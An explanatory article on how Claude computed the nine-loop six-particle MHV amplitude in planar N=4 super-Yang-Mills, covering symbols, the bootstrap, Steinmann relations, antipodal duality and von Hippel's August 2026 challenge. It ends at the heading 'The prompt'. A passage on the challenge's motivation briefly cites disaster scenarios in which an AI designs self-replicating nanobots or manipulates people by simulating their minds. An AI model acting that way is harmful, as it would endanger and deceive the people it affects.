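# How Claude carried out the nine-loop N=4 super-Yang-Mills computation

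## What Claude was asked to compute

In late August 2026, two physicists at the AI company Anthropic had its language model, Claude, compute a formula from theoretical particle physics, the nine-loop six-particle scattering amplitude in planar N=4 super-Yang-Mills theory. Human physicists had reached eight loops in 2023. Anthropic published the result on 25 September 2026 in *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops*, a guest post by Matt von Hippel, a science writer who had worked on lower-loop versions of the problem as a physicist.

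### Amplitudes and loops

A scattering amplitude is the formula physicists use to calculate the probability of a given outcome when particles collide. It takes the energies and directions of the incoming and outgoing particles and gives a complex number, whose squared absolute value determines the probability. Predictions for the Large Hadron Collider, the accelerator near Geneva, start from such formulas. The SLAC physicist Lance Dixon (2025) gave the Higgs boson as an example in *Another 8 Loop Form Factor in Planar N=4 SYM*. Most Higgs bosons at the collider come from the fusion of two gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, and the first estimate of the production rate is the square of a single amplitude.

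Nobody has an exact amplitude for a process like that, so physicists approximate it by a series in powers of the coupling, the number that measures the strength of the force. The first term covers the simplest way for the collision to happen, and later terms add the possibility that further particles appear and vanish along the way. In diagrams of the collision, these short-lived particles trace closed loops. The momentum flowing round a loop can take any value, so each loop requires an integral over the four components of its momentum. A nine-loop calculation has nine of these integrals, all interdependent.

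Most collider predictions stop at two or three loops, partly because the amount of computation grows exponentially with each loop (张, 2026, *仅用数天时间，大模型Claude完成散射振幅九圈计算*, in the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*). Until 2025, the best calculation for two gluons turning into a Higgs boson and another gluon in quantum chromodynamics (QCD), the real theory of the strong force, had two loops. There is also less to gain from going further. The strong coupling is only about a tenth at collider energies, so each new term usually shifts the prediction by less than the one before. At some point, other uncertainties, such as the exact make-up of the colliding protons, matter more.

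### A theory that describes no real particles

The nine-loop amplitude belongs to N=4 super-Yang-Mills, a simpler relative of QCD. Both theories build on the framework that Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills published in 1954. In N=4 super-Yang-Mills, four supersymmetries give the gluon partners with different spin: four kinds of gluino with spin one half and six kinds of scalar with spin zero. All of these particles are massless, and no experiment has found any of the partners. The coupling in QCD grows at low energies until the force confines quarks inside protons, but in N=4 super-Yang-Mills it is the same at every energy, so the theory has no protons or anything else that resembles ordinary matter.

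"Planar" refers to a second simplification. In QCD, the charge of the strong force, called colour, comes in three kinds. In the planar limit, the number of colours, N_c, goes to infinity while the combination g² = N_c g_YM²/(4π)² stays fixed, where g_YM is the original coupling. Only diagrams that can be drawn on a flat sheet without crossing lines then contribute.

Physicists study this theory to eight or nine loops mainly to develop methods. Dixon and Li (2026), in *Eight loop form factors, amplitudes and patterns in planar N=4 super-Yang-Mills theory*, credited it with a key role in modern techniques for amplitudes. It is also the standard example of a conjectured equivalence between theories with gravity and theories without. Its link to real physics is looser. For the process with a Higgs boson and three gluons, the most complicated part of the QCD answer is the same as the answer to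 a closely related problem in the N=4 theory. Physicists had known this through two loops, and a recent three-loop QCD calculation, restricted to the limit of many colours, agreed. Dixon and Li put the word "something" in quotation marks when describing what the simpler theory teaches about QCD, and added that the connection is not always precise.

High loop orders help in studying whether the series in the coupling converges. In most quantum field theories it diverges, however small the coupling is. In planar N=4 super-Yang-Mills, Dixon and Li expect it to converge when g² is below 1/16, and each coefficient should then eventually be roughly −16 times the one before. For one quantity related to the six-particle amplitude, the ratios at six, seven and eight loops are close to −16 over part of the range. For the six-particle amplitude itself, the ratios were still changing at eight loops in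 some regions, and a ninth coefficient adds one more ratio to the sequence.

### Six gluons and three ratios

Six is the smallest number of particles for which the theory's amplitudes are hard to compute. Amplitudes with four and five particles are already known to all loops, as Papathanasiou (2020) noted in *Origin of Six-Gluon Amplitude at Finite Coupling*. They follow a closed formula called the BDS ansatz, named after Zvi Bern, Dixon and Vladimir Smirnov. With six particles, the formula needs a correction that must be calculated at each loop order.

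The difficulty also depends on helicity, the direction of a particle's spin relative to its motion, which is either plus or minus. If one counts all six gluons as outgoing, amplitudes with fewer than two minuses vanish in this theory. The first nonzero amplitudes have two minuses and four pluses. Physicists call them maximally helicity violating (MHV), and Claude computed this case. The case of three minuses and three pluses, called next-to-MHV, is harder. Amplitudes with four minuses and two pluses are the mirror image of MHV and add no new information. Supersymmetry relates the amplitudes for gluinos and scalars to those for gluons, so physicists use the terms "six-particle amplitude" and "six-gluon amplitude" almost interchangeably.

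Six massless particles have 18 independent momentum components between them. Conservation of energy and momentum removes four, and the freedom to rotate or boost the whole collision removes another six, which leaves eight. The planar theory has an additional hidden symmetry, dual conformal symmetry, that removes five more. Apart from a factor that physicists already know, the amplitude depends on just three numbers:

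u = s₁₂s₄₅ / (s₁₂₃s₃₄₅)

v = s₂₃s₅₆ / (s₂₃₄s₁₂₃)

w = s₃₄s₆₁ / (s₃₄₅s₂₃₄)

Here s₁₂ = (p₁ + p₂)² is the square of the combined momentum of particles 1 and 2, and s₁₂₃ = (p₁ + p₂ + p₃)² is the same quantity for particles 1, 2 and 3. The numerator and denominator of each ratio have the same power of energy, so the units cancel.

The factor that physicists already know is infinite. A massless gluon can emit other gluons with almost no energy, or in almost exactly its own direction, and the loop integrals blow up in those regions. These are the infrared divergences. To handle them, physicists carry out the integrals in slightly fewer or more than four dimensions, 4 − 2ε, so that the infinities appear as inverse powers of ε. In this theory the pattern of those terms is the same at every order, and the BDS ansatz captures all of it. One can therefore divide it out once and for all:

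amplitude = (BDS-like factor) × ρ × E(u, v, w)

The BDS-like factor is a variant of the ansatz with the same infinities, ρ is a constant that depends only on the coupling, and E is finite. Multiplying E by the other two factors recovers the full amplitude. The split is not unique, because finite pieces can be moved from one factor to another. Caron-Huot, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *The Cosmic Galois Group and Extended Steinmann Relations*, chose it so that E falls in the smallest possible class of functions. Expanding E in powers of g² gives E⁽¹⁾ at one loop, E⁽²⁾ at two, and so on. The nine-loop amplitude is E⁽⁹⁾, the coefficient of g¹⁸.

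### Polylogarithms, coproducts and symbols

At one loop the finite function fits on a line:

E⁽¹⁾ = Li₂(1 − 1/u) + Li₂(1 − 1/v) + Li₂(1 − 1/w)

Li₂ is the dilogarithm, the simplest relative of the ordinary logarithm. One obtains it by integrating a logarithm once more:

Li₂(x) = −∫₀ˣ ln(1 − t) dt/t

Polylogarithms are built by repeated integration. Each step takes a function already in the family, divides it by t minus some constant, and integrates the result. The number of nested integrations is the weight. The logarithm is the integral of a simple fraction, so it has weight 1, and Li₂ has weight 2. In *Six-Gluon Amplitudes in Planar N=4 Super-Yang-Mills Theory*, Caron-Huot, Dixon and colleagues (2019) worked from the observation that every term in the L-loop function has weight exactly 2L. At nine loops the weight is 18.

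Functions with 18 nested integrations are close to unusable in their raw form, partly because the same function can appear in many guises that look nothing alike. Differentiation offers a way out, since it undoes one integration at a time. For the dilogarithm,

d Li₂(x) = −ln(1 − x) d ln x

The right-hand side has two parts, a function of weight 1 and the logarithm whose differential multiplies it. Writing them side by side gives the coproduct of Li₂(x):

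−ln(1 − x) ⊗ ln x

The sign ⊗ only keeps the two entries in order. More generally, a coproduct splits a function into pieces of lower weight whose weights add up to the original. The version that matters most for this problem has one piece of weight n − 1 and one of weight 1, and it amounts to the list of the function's first derivatives. The weight n − 1 piece is again a polylogarithm, so one can split it in the same way, and continue until only logarithms remain. Dropping the "ln" signs then leaves the symbol. For the dilogarithm a single further step is enough:

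symbol of Li₂(x) = −(1 − x) ⊗ x

Physicists call a string like (1 − x) ⊗ x a word, and its entries letters. The symbol of a function of weight n is a sum of n-letter words, each word multiplied by a rational number.

The gain becomes clear with an identity that Leonhard Euler knew in the eighteenth century:

Li₂(x) + Li₂(1 − x) + ln x ln(1 − x) = π²/6

The identity is easier to prove with symbols than from the integrals. The two dilogarithms contribute −(1 − x) ⊗ x and −x ⊗ (1 − x). By the product rule, the product of logarithms contributes the same two words with plus signs, so the sum is zero.

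But the right-hand side of Euler's identity is π²/6, not zero. Constants have no symbol because their derivatives are zero. A constant like π²/6 multiplied by a polylogarithm of lower weight also has no symbol. Using the identity from symbols alone and setting x to one half would give Li₂(1/2) as about −0.24, when the true value is about +0.58. The missing constants are mostly zeta values, such as ζ₂ (which equals π²/6), ζ₃ and ζ₄.

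A complete answer therefore needs more than the symbol. Caron-Huot and colleagues note that a function of several variables can be specified by all its first derivatives and its value at one point. For the six-particle amplitude that point is u = v = w = 1, where the functions reduce to combinations of zeta values. Papers in this area report results "at symbol level" or "at function level", and a function-level result is the stronger claim. In the function space that Dixon and Li used for a simpler eight-loop quantity, the symbol accounts for only 1,251 of the 1,495 functions of weight 8.

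### The size of the answer

Applying the same rule to the one-loop amplitude gives a symbol with six words: u ⊗ (1 − u) minus u ⊗ u, and the same pair for v and for w. At higher loops the words grow longer, and three further letters come in. The full alphabet for six particles has nine: the three ratios themselves, the result of subtracting each ratio from 1, and three more letters called y_u, y_v and y_w.

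The y letters involve a square root. With Δ = (1 − u − v − w)² − 4uvw and z± = ½(−1 + u + v + w ± √Δ), the letter y_u is (u − z₊)/(u − z₋), and the other two follow the same pattern. Changing the sign of the root turns each y into 1/y and leaves u, v and w unchanged, which corresponds to reflecting the collision in a mirror. The nine letters are conjectured to suffice at every loop order, and the conjecture had held through eight loops.

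Nine letters make 81 possible two-letter words, and the one-loop amplitude uses six of them. Each additional loop adds two letters to each word, which multiplies the number of possible words by 81. There are 9¹⁶ possible words at eight loops, about 1.9 × 10¹⁵, and 9¹⁸ at nine loops, about 1.5 × 10¹⁷. A file with one byte per coefficient for all the nine-loop words would be about 150 million gigabytes.

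Most of those combinations cannot occur. A list of words is the symbol of a function only if the function's mixed second derivatives are the same in either order of differentiation. The word u ⊗ v alone fails this test. Its function would have derivative (ln u)/v with respect to v and zero with respect to u. Differentiating the first by u gives 1/(uv), but differentiating the second by v gives zero, so no such function exists. The sum u ⊗ v + v ⊗ u passes because it is the symbol of ln u ln v. For two-letter words, Caron-Huot and colleagues found that this condition gives 26 equations, which reduce the 81 possibilities to 55. The condition applies to every neighbouring pair of letters in a longer word, so it rules out a larger share of the possibilities as words get longer. Physical requirements restrict the words further, starting with the first letter, which must be u, v or w.

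Even so, the remaining answers are enormous. Dixon and Liu (2023) set the eight-loop record in *An Eight Loop Amplitude via Antipodal Duality*, starting from a simpler quantity with only six letters. The eight-loop symbol of that quantity has more than 1.67 billion terms when written out in full. That is about one in 1,700 of the sixteen-letter words that six letters allow, so the symbol is sparse but still far too long to handle as a plain list. Writing the six-particle amplitude directly in polylogarithms is no better. Dixon and Liu estimated that the number of functions needed grows about fivefold with each step in weight and might reach a billion at seven loops. At that rate, nine loops would need several hundred billion.

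Physicists avoid writing such expressions out by storing coproducts in a nested form. They build a catalogue of basis functions, weight by weight. The entry for a weight-11 function, for example, lists its nine derivatives as combinations of weight-10 functions in the catalogue, along with its value at the point u = v = w = 1. Those weight-10 functions have their own entries, and so on down to plain logarithms. This saves space because the same lower-weight functions appear repeatedly in the higher-weight ones. The catalogue available in 2023 reached weight 11. The eight-loop amplitude has weight 16, so the file on SLAC's *Cosmically Normalized Six-Point Amplitudes* page contains its fifth derivatives, written in terms of weight-11 functions. The nine-loop amplitude has weight 18, so it takes seven derivatives to reach the same catalogue.

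Claude's answer is larger again. One part of it alone expands to 30 billion terms, according to 新智元's *Claude刷新物理学世界纪录！单挑基于杨振宁理论9圈难题* (2026), a Chinese news report.

Von Hippel saw the problem's size as the main obstacle. On his blog, in 4gravitons' *It Got to My Field* (2026), he wrote that the problem had a clear recipe, which physicists had refined over several papers, but that he had expected it to be hard without a great deal of computer power. The recipe is the bootstrap, in which one writes down every function the answer could be and eliminates candidates until one remains. In 4gravitons' *Hexagon Functions VI* (2019), written after the seven-loop calculation, he had compared it to a word jumble, in which one starts with the right alphabet and then tries the combinations.

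## How physicists got from three loops to eight

Physicists first used the bootstrap on the six-particle amplitude in 2011 and obtained nearly all of the three-loop symbol. By 2023 they had reached eight loops. The list of candidate functions grows quickly with each loop, and most of the progress came from new restrictions that kept it short. The step from seven loops to eight relied instead on an unexpected link to another calculation.

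### Three loops from an assumed alphabet

Physicists calculated the two-loop amplitude by carrying out the integrals, and their first exact formula contained a great many polylogarithms. In 2010, Goncharov, Spradlin, Vergu and Volovich used the symbol to reduce that formula to a few lines. The shorter formula's symbol contained only the nine letters of today's six-particle alphabet.

Dixon, Drummond and Henn (2011), in *Bootstrapping the three-loop hexagon*, assumed that the same letters would be enough at three loops. A three-loop symbol has six-letter words, and nine letters make 531,441 of them. They started with the most general combination of these words and listed the conditions the answer had to satisfy. It had to be the symbol of an actual function. Every word had to begin with u, v or w, since any other first letter would give the amplitude a singularity in an unphysical place. The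 answer had to stay the same when u, v and w were reordered or the collision was reflected in a mirror. They worked with the logarithm of the correction to the BDS formula, which has to vanish when two neighbouring gluons become parallel. Finally, they used predictions for gluons that are almost parallel.

These requirements left 26 unknown numbers, and a condition on the last letter of each word reduced them to two. Neither affects the symbol in a certain high-energy limit, where other physicists had already predicted the leading behaviour. The symbol matched that prediction, which was good evidence for the assumed alphabet.

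Dixon, Drummond, von Hippel and Pennington published the full three-loop function in 2013, and a four-loop result followed in 2014. The method still depended on outside data at this stage, and the review *Bootstrapping six-gluon scattering in planar N=4 super-Yang-Mills theory* (2014) described data from the near-parallel and high-energy limits as essential.

### Five loops and the Steinmann relations

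The next restriction came from an old result about discontinuities. Following ln x once around x = 0 shifts its value by 2πi, and polylogarithms have jumps of the same kind. In an amplitude, a discontinuity in s₂₃₄, the squared combined momentum of particles 2, 3 and 4, appears when those particles together have enough energy to produce real particles partway through the collision.

The particle groups 234 and 345 overlap, because they share particles 3 and 4 but neither contains the other. Under the Steinmann relations, which hold in any quantum field theory, an amplitude cannot have a double discontinuity in two overlapping groups. Its discontinuity in s₂₃₄ therefore has no discontinuity in s₃₄₅.

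The rule is easier to apply with a different choice of letters:

a = u/(vw) and d = (1 − u)/u

Replacing u by v, v by w and w by u turns a into b and d into e, and repeating the replacement gives c and f. These six letters and the three y letters are together equivalent to the original nine. Of the three-particle quantities, a contains only s₂₃₄, b only s₃₄₅ and c only s₁₂₃. Because the first letters of a word describe the function's successive discontinuities, the Steinmann relations forbid words that begin with two different letters from a, b and c, such as a ⊗ b.

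Caron-Huot, Dixon, von Hippel and a colleague (2016), in *Bootstrapping a Five-Loop Amplitude Using Steinmann Relations*, applied the Steinmann relations to the six-particle amplitude. Earlier papers had divided the amplitude by the BDS ansatz, which has three-particle discontinuities of its own, so the resulting functions did not obey the relations. Dividing by the BDS-like factor avoids this problem. The relations reduced the number of candidate functions from 88 to 39 at weight 4, which two loops require, and from 6,916 to 839 at weight 8.

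With so few candidates left, the team no longer needed outside data. In the high-energy limit the amplitude contains powers of a large logarithm, and the lower-loop amplitudes determine the coefficients of all but the two lowest powers. Through five loops, those coefficients fixed everything the other constraints had left open. According to *The Steinmann Cluster Bootstrap for N=4 Super Yang-Mills Amplitudes* (2020), the Steinmann relations were also instrumental in computing the two kinds of seven-particle amplitude, one to three loops and the other to four.

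### Smaller spaces for six and seven loops

In 2019, a team of six that again included von Hippel published two companion papers, one on the space of functions and one on the amplitudes. They extended the Steinmann relations to every neighbouring pair of letters, so that a and b can never be adjacent in a word. Caron-Huot and colleagues gave a physical argument for this. Crossing from one branch of the function to another involves removing letters from the front of its words, so if the rule for the first two letters holds on every branch, it should also hold for every later pair.

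They also restricted the constants. A candidate can contain constants that the symbol does not record. These are multiple zeta values, a family that includes ζ₂ and ζ₃, and there are 47 of them through weight 12. When the team repeatedly differentiated the known amplitudes, only five of these constants appeared as independent functions: ζ₄, ζ₆, ζ₈, ζ₁₀ and ζ₁₂. The others appeared only in fixed combinations with something else. More generally, the functions left after many derivatives seemed to belong to the same small space at every loop order. The team called this the coaction principle, after the coaction, a more careful form of the coproduct.

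The principle works only after the amplitude is divided by the constant ρ. At three loops, for example, ρ removes a term 8ζ₃² that would otherwise break the pattern. Both new rules fit all the known amplitudes, but nobody has proved that they hold at every loop order. At weight 10, which five loops require, the new rules reduced the number of candidates from the 3,434 left by the original Steinmann relations to 1,214.

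### Reducing the candidates to one

Once the space is ready, the bootstrap writes the amplitude as a sum of all the candidates, each multiplied by an unknown rational number. Physicists then use what they know about the amplitude to determine those numbers:

- **Symmetry.** The MHV function stays the same under any reordering of u, v and w, and under mirror reflection.
- **Final letter.** Supersymmetry restricts the amplitude's derivatives, so every word must end in d, e, f or one of the y letters.
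- **Collinear limit.** When two neighbouring gluons become exactly parallel they act as one, and the six-particle amplitude must reduce to the five-particle amplitude.
- **Multi-Regge limit.** This is the high-energy limit mentioned above, in which four outgoing particles fly apart with very different speeds along the beam. Physicists can predict the amplitude there at any loop order.
- **Near-collinear expansion.** Here the two gluons are almost parallel, and a small number T measures how far they are from being exactly so. The amplitude becomes a series in powers of T.

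The last of these relies on the fact that an MHV amplitude in this theory is equivalent to a Wilson loop, a quantity defined on a closed polygon whose edges are the gluon momenta. Near the collinear limit, physicists can treat the polygon as a tube of energy with a few excitations travelling along it. One excitation contributes at order T, while two excitations, or two gluons bound together, contribute at order T². This series is called an operator product expansion (OPE), and the properties of the excitations can be calculated exactly.

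Caron-Huot and colleagues recorded how many unknown numbers remained after each step. These are their counts for the MHV amplitude:

| Constraint | 1 loop | 2 loops | 3 loops | 4 loops | 5 loops | 6 loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All candidates | 6 | 27 | 105 | 372 | 1,214 | 3,692 |
| Symmetry | 2 | 7 | 22 | 66 | 197 | 567 |
| Final letter | 1 | 4 | 11 | 30 | 85 | 236 |
| Collinear limit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
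| Multi-Regge, highest power of the logarithm | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Multi-Regge, all powers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Near-collinear, order T | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Near-collinear, order T² | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The starting count at six loops is slightly uncertain. From three loops on, the counts also leave out up to three unknowns in ρ, which later steps determined.

The one-loop column is small enough to work through by hand. Ten functions of weight 2 have the right alphabet and first letters. Six are products of two logarithms chosen from ln a, ln b and ln c. Three are the dilogarithms Li₂(1 − 1/u), Li₂(1 − 1/v) and Li₂(1 − 1/w), and the tenth is the constant ζ₂. The Steinmann relations rule out ln a ln b, ln b ln c and ln c ln a. The coaction principle allows ζ₂ only as part of the combinations ln²a + 4ζ₂, ln²b + 4ζ₂ and ln²c + 4ζ₂. That leaves the six candidates in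 the table.

Symmetry requires the three dilogarithms to have the same coefficient, and likewise the three squared logarithms:

E⁽¹⁾ = α [Li₂(1 − 1/u) + Li₂(1 − 1/v) + Li₂(1 − 1/w)] + β [ln²a + ln²b + ln²c + 12ζ₂]

The symbol of ln²a is 2 a ⊗ a, which ends in a forbidden letter. The same goes for b and c, so β must be zero. The words of the dilogarithms end in d, e and f, which is allowed. To find α, let v go to zero while u + w goes to 1, which makes two of the gluons parallel. The sum of the three dilogarithms then becomes

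−½ ln²v − ½ ln²(u/w) − 2ζ₂

The five-particle amplitude requires exactly this expression, so α = 1. The result is the one-loop amplitude, and the only integrals involved are those that define the dilogarithm.

At two loops the same steps reduce 27 candidates to 7, then 4, then none, and the pattern continues through four loops. Even at six loops, symmetry and the final-letter condition remove more than nine-tenths of the unknowns. Caron-Huot and colleagues noted in the companion paper that there are more physical constraints than the method needs. The main difficulty is building the space of functions.

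### A leftover parameter at six loops

At six loops, one unknown coefficient remained until the last step. It multiplied a function the team named Z, whose words all end in a y letter. Near the collinear limit, such a function shrinks too fast to contribute at order T. Z also vanishes in the multi-Regge limit, for reasons the team did not fully understand. The space contains no function of this kind below weight 12, so the problem could not have arisen before six loops. The order-T² terms fixed the coefficient, and the contribution from a bound state of two gluons alone was enough.

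A similar function appeared at seven loops. The full near-collinear calculation now took a lot of computation, so the team looked at the origin, where u, v and w all go to zero. Through six loops, the logarithm of the correction to the BDS formula had never contained more than two powers of logarithms there. The leftover function contained as many as fourteen, in terms like ln⁶u ln⁴v ln⁴w, and the team chose its coefficient to cancel these terms. The pattern had not been proved, but the completed amplitude agreed with the near-collinear predictions the team checked at orders T and T².

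Such patterns can fail. Physicists had found a relation between the MHV amplitude at each loop order and the next-to-MHV amplitude one loop lower. The relation held through five loops but broke down at six. If the team had used it as a constraint, they would have gotten the wrong coefficient for Z.

### A simpler quantity reaches eight loops first

Meanwhile, Dixon and others were applying the bootstrap to a form factor, a quantity like an amplitude that involves an operator as well as particles. This one has three gluons, and its operator couples to them much as a Higgs boson does when the top quark is very heavy. It depends on three ratios, u = s₁₂/q², v = s₂₃/q² and w = s₃₁/q², where q is the operator's momentum. Because u + v + w = 1, only two of them are independent. The alphabet has six letters, a to f, defined by the same formulas as before but with these new ratios.

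Dixon, Gürdoğan and colleagues (2022) took the form factor from five loops to eight in *Bootstrapping a Stress-Tensor Form Factor through Eight Loops*. Besides the usual conditions, they used rules they had noticed in the lower-loop results. For example, the letter d never stands next to a or e, and certain groups of three letters never occur. They also found relations among the possible word endings. They had not derived these rules from the physics of the form factor. To determine the final unknowns, they used a version of the near-collinear expansion for form factors, which one of the four, Matthias Wilhelm, had recently developed with Amit Sever and Alexander Tumanov.

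The physicists solved the equations with finite-field arithmetic, which keeps only the remainder after dividing by a large prime. This stops the numerators and denominators of fractions from growing during a long calculation. They then reconstructed the true fractions from the remainders.

### Antipodal duality

After finishing the eight-loop form factor, the same four physicists noticed that its symbol at lower loops was the six-gluon symbol written backwards. *Folding Amplitudes into Form Factors* (Dixon, Gürdoğan and colleagues, 2021) announced the relation before the full form-factor paper appeared. The physicists named it antipodal duality after the antipode, the operation that reverses symbols.

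Since both quantities use the names u, v and w, they put hats on the amplitude's ratios. The two sets are related by

û = vw / ((1 − v)(1 − w))

and the two similar formulas for v̂ and ŵ. The form factor has only two independent variables and the amplitude has three, so the formulas reach only a surface within the space of amplitude variables. On this surface the quantity Δ is zero. All three y letters then equal 1 and drop out of the symbol, which leaves six letters on each side. To go from the form factor to the amplitude, one replaces a by d̂ and d by the square root of â, does the same for the other letters, and reverses each word. When words have an odd number of letters the sign also changes, but amplitudes have even weight.

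At two loops the form factor has twelve words. Two of them, with their coefficients, are

4 b ⊗ d ⊗ d ⊗ d and 2 b ⊗ b ⊗ b ⊗ d

The other ten follow by symmetry. Reversing the first word gives 4 d ⊗ d ⊗ d ⊗ b. In a symbol, a square root counts as half of the letter under it, so each d becomes ½ â. Three of them give a factor of ⅛, and b becomes ê. The result is

½ â ⊗ â ⊗ â ⊗ ê

The second word, which has only one d, becomes â ⊗ ê ⊗ ê ⊗ ê. Both words appear in the two-loop amplitude on the surface, with these coefficients.

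Dixon and colleagues found the same match at every order through seven loops, where the form factor's symbol has 92,954,568 terms, so a coincidence seems very unlikely. The duality also holds for many of the constants that the symbol leaves out. For example, in a notation where zeta values are also written as words, the five-loop amplitude at û = v̂ = ŵ = 1 contains the term −2688 f₃,₇, and the form factor at the corresponding point contains −2688 f₇,₃. The duality makes no prediction for terms that contain π, because mathematicians have no definition of the antipode for them.

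Nobody has yet derived the duality or found a physical reason for it. The first letter of a word describes a function's discontinuities and the last describes its derivatives, so the duality exchanges the two. The 2021 paper called the relation "doubly bizarre". The duality does explain the puzzling rules for neighbouring letters in the form factor, which are the amplitude's extended Steinmann relations and integrability conditions in reverse. Later work traced the duality to a broader one for a form factor with four particles, but by 2023 physicists had established the broader duality only at two loops, so this explanation itself rested on an observed pattern.

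### The eight-loop amplitude

Dixon's group now had an eight-loop form factor and a seven-loop amplitude. In 2023, Dixon and Liu used the duality to bring the amplitude to eight loops as well. Reversing a single word is easy, but a symbol in nested form can't simply be read backwards, so they expanded it in sections according to the last three letters. The largest section they listed had about 95 million terms. As a check, they counted the terms before and after and got 1,671,656,292 both times.

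This gave them the symbol on the surface, but the amplitude also depends on the y letters, which do not appear there. Dixon and Liu worked with the amplitude's fifth derivatives, which have weight 11. They had to find 424 independent ones, and the reversed symbol supplied the 108 that involve no y letter. Writing each of the other 316 as a combination of catalogue functions would have required 236,175 unknown coefficients.

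They used the rules for neighbouring letters to find them. For example, the order of differentiation does not matter, so a derivative with respect to û and then y_u must agree with one taken in the opposite order, and knowing one side gives information about the other. They worked outwards in layers, starting with derivatives in which a y letter appears only at the far end from the last letter. The final layer had 58,128 unknowns, which they solved for using finite-field arithmetic.

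Only three numbers in the symbol remained undetermined, and they multiplied relatives of Z, which vanish on the whole surface. The amplitude's behaviour at the origin fixed two of them, and Dixon and Liu fixed the third while working out the constants. The constants introduced 53,033 more coefficients. The neighbour rules and symmetry reduced these to 65, the collinear limit to 17, and the behaviour at the origin to 2. Dixon and Liu fixed one of the last two by assuming that the full function had no more independent fifth derivatives than its symbol, and the other by using a single term of the near-collinear expansion.

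Above weight 11, Dixon and Liu determined 16 more constants at the point û = v̂ = ŵ = 1 by requiring consistency along several lines. They then compared the amplitude with predictions they had not used, including its behaviour in the multi-Regge limit and the rest of the order-T terms, and all of them agreed. The constants that the duality predicts beyond the symbol also agreed, so the calculation both used the duality and tested it at eight loops.

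### Prospects for a ninth loop

There were two conceivable ways to reach nine loops, and Claude later used both. One was to bootstrap the amplitude directly. The number of candidates had been roughly tripling with each loop, so there would be about 100,000 at nine loops. That many unknowns might be manageable, but the candidates would be functions of weight 18, far beyond the existing catalogue. In their 2026 paper, Dixon and Li wrote that matching the amplitude to its value on the surface "will be indispensable" for going beyond eight loops.

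But the duality can only supply that value if someone first computes the nine-loop form factor. In *Transforming the Bootstrap*, Cai, Merz and colleagues (2024) estimated that the number of unknowns and the number of equations each grow about fourfold with each loop, so the computational work grows at least sixteenfold. Based on this scaling, and not on measured running times, they expected the method to become infeasible beyond about nine loops, even for the simpler quantity.

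Dixon and Li had just completed another eight-loop calculation, of a form factor with a different operator. Physicists had previously known that form factor to six loops. Dixon and Li shortened the work by building functions from both ends. A weight-16 function has words of sixteen letters. They took 1,495 functions of weight 8 for the front halves and 403 possible combinations of letters for the back halves, and joined them with a matrix of 602,485 unknown numbers. In a suitable form, all the entries that affect the symbol were integers, and the calculation needed only one ten-digit prime. They also found a rule for part of the answer that gives coefficients at one loop order from those at lower orders, and checked it through ten loops.

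Cai and colleagues, including Dixon, Kyle Cranmer of the University of Wisconsin–Madison and François Charton of Meta, hoped to find such patterns by machine. They trained transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, on the form factor with the simpler operator. A symbol suits transformers because it is a list of words, each with an integer coefficient. In one experiment, the network received part of the symbol at a given loop order and predicted the coefficients of other words. In another, it received coefficients from one loop order and predicted a related coefficient at the next. It reached more than 98% accuracy on both tasks.

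The group used known results through seven loops and said it aimed to show that a network could learn the structure. An accuracy of 98% would still leave tens of millions of errors in a symbol with 1.67 billion terms. But proposed coefficients are much easier to check than to find. One five-loop example has four words that differ only in two neighbouring letters, with coefficients 72, −88, −72 and 56. Integrability requires the first two to have the same sum as the last two, and both pairs sum to −16. If a network got just one of the four wrong, the sums would no longer match.

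Most of the same group followed this with *Recurrent Features of Amplitudes in Planar N=4 Super Yang-Mills Theory* (2025). In September 2026, the month Anthropic announced the nine-loop result, *Learning Scattering Amplitudes with Transformer Reinforcement Learning* took up the same problem with a network that learns by trial and reward.

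## The August 2026 challenge and the instructions Claude received

On 7 August 2026, von Hippel challenged AI companies to solve one of the big open problems in his old field. On his blog, in 4 gravitons' *It Only Counts When AI Gets to My Field* (2026), he listed results that would make him start to worry about AI:

- finding out whether N=8 supergravity, the theory of gravity with the most supersymmetry, gives infinite answers at seven loops
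- computing the six-particle amplitude in N=4 super-Yang-Mills to nine loops
- going one loop past the record in calculations for gravitational waves or particle colliders

The AI could use only the kind of computer resources an academic can get. Von Hippel set no limit in dollars or processor hours, and academic resources vary a lot. Earlier that summer, in a 4gravitons post about the field's yearly conference, he had mentioned a calculation that took 100,000 processor hours on supercomputers.

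The same report describes physicists' progress on the last item on the list. Calculations for gravitational waves had reached about four loops, and some of the remaining integrals were too hard for any publicly available program. One speaker estimated that predictions for the Large Hadron Collider would probably need three loops to be accurate to 1%. Physicists were also already making some use of AI. Another speaker presented a general formula that he and a colleague had found with Claude's help, which describes a geometric object related to water waves. Von Hippel wanted something bigger than the "student-level results" he had seen.

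Von Hippel credited the idea for the nine-loop test to Anastasia Volovich and to discussions at Lancefest, a conference held in June in honour of Lance Dixon. Volovich, who had helped to shorten the two-loop formula in 2010, was one of the speakers. She called the nine-loop calculation "a benchmark – or a 'challenge'" for judging any "AI takeover".

### Why he chose a computational problem

The title of the August post was a joke about experts who doubt AI until it reaches their own subject. After the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, Go players could say their game was too complex for a machine, until AlphaGo proved them wrong. After AlphaFold succeeded in predicting the shapes of proteins, scientists in other fields could say they had no comparable dataset. Von Hippel knew he might be making the same mistake, but he still thought scattering amplitudes were special.

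His reason was that the open problems are hard because the amount of computation grows so fast with each loop. In principle, physicists could solve any problem on his list with known methods if they had enough computing power. An AI that solved one on an academic's budget would therefore have found a way around a limit that everyone expected to matter.

He connected this to the debate about the dangers of AI. In some disaster scenarios, an AI designs self-replicating nanobots with computer models of molecules, or manipulates people by simulating their minds. Critics have replied that no one could build enough computers to run such simulations. Von Hippel thought an AI could do such things only if it found an approach that needed much less computation. He thought that an amplitude problem would be a harmless way to test for this ability.

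In his guest post for Anthropic, von Hippel added that progress in mathematics comes from new ideas, and that nobody knows how hard an idea is to find until someone has found it. Computation "felt more solid" to him. He also wanted a problem he could judge for himself, because some well-informed people had told him that superintelligence was a few years away, and others, equally well-informed, that language models were close to their limits. He had worked on the five-, six- and seven-loop amplitudes, so he knew how difficult this kind of calculation was.

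Von Hippel had expected the ninth loop to need either a great deal of computing power or a new technique. After seeing the result, he wrote on 4gravitons that it had needed neither. Claude followed the known method, and the calculation fitted within an academic budget. Claude therefore met the challenge as he had worded it, but the result is weak evidence that AI can get around computational limits, because the computation was easier than he had expected.

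### The prompt

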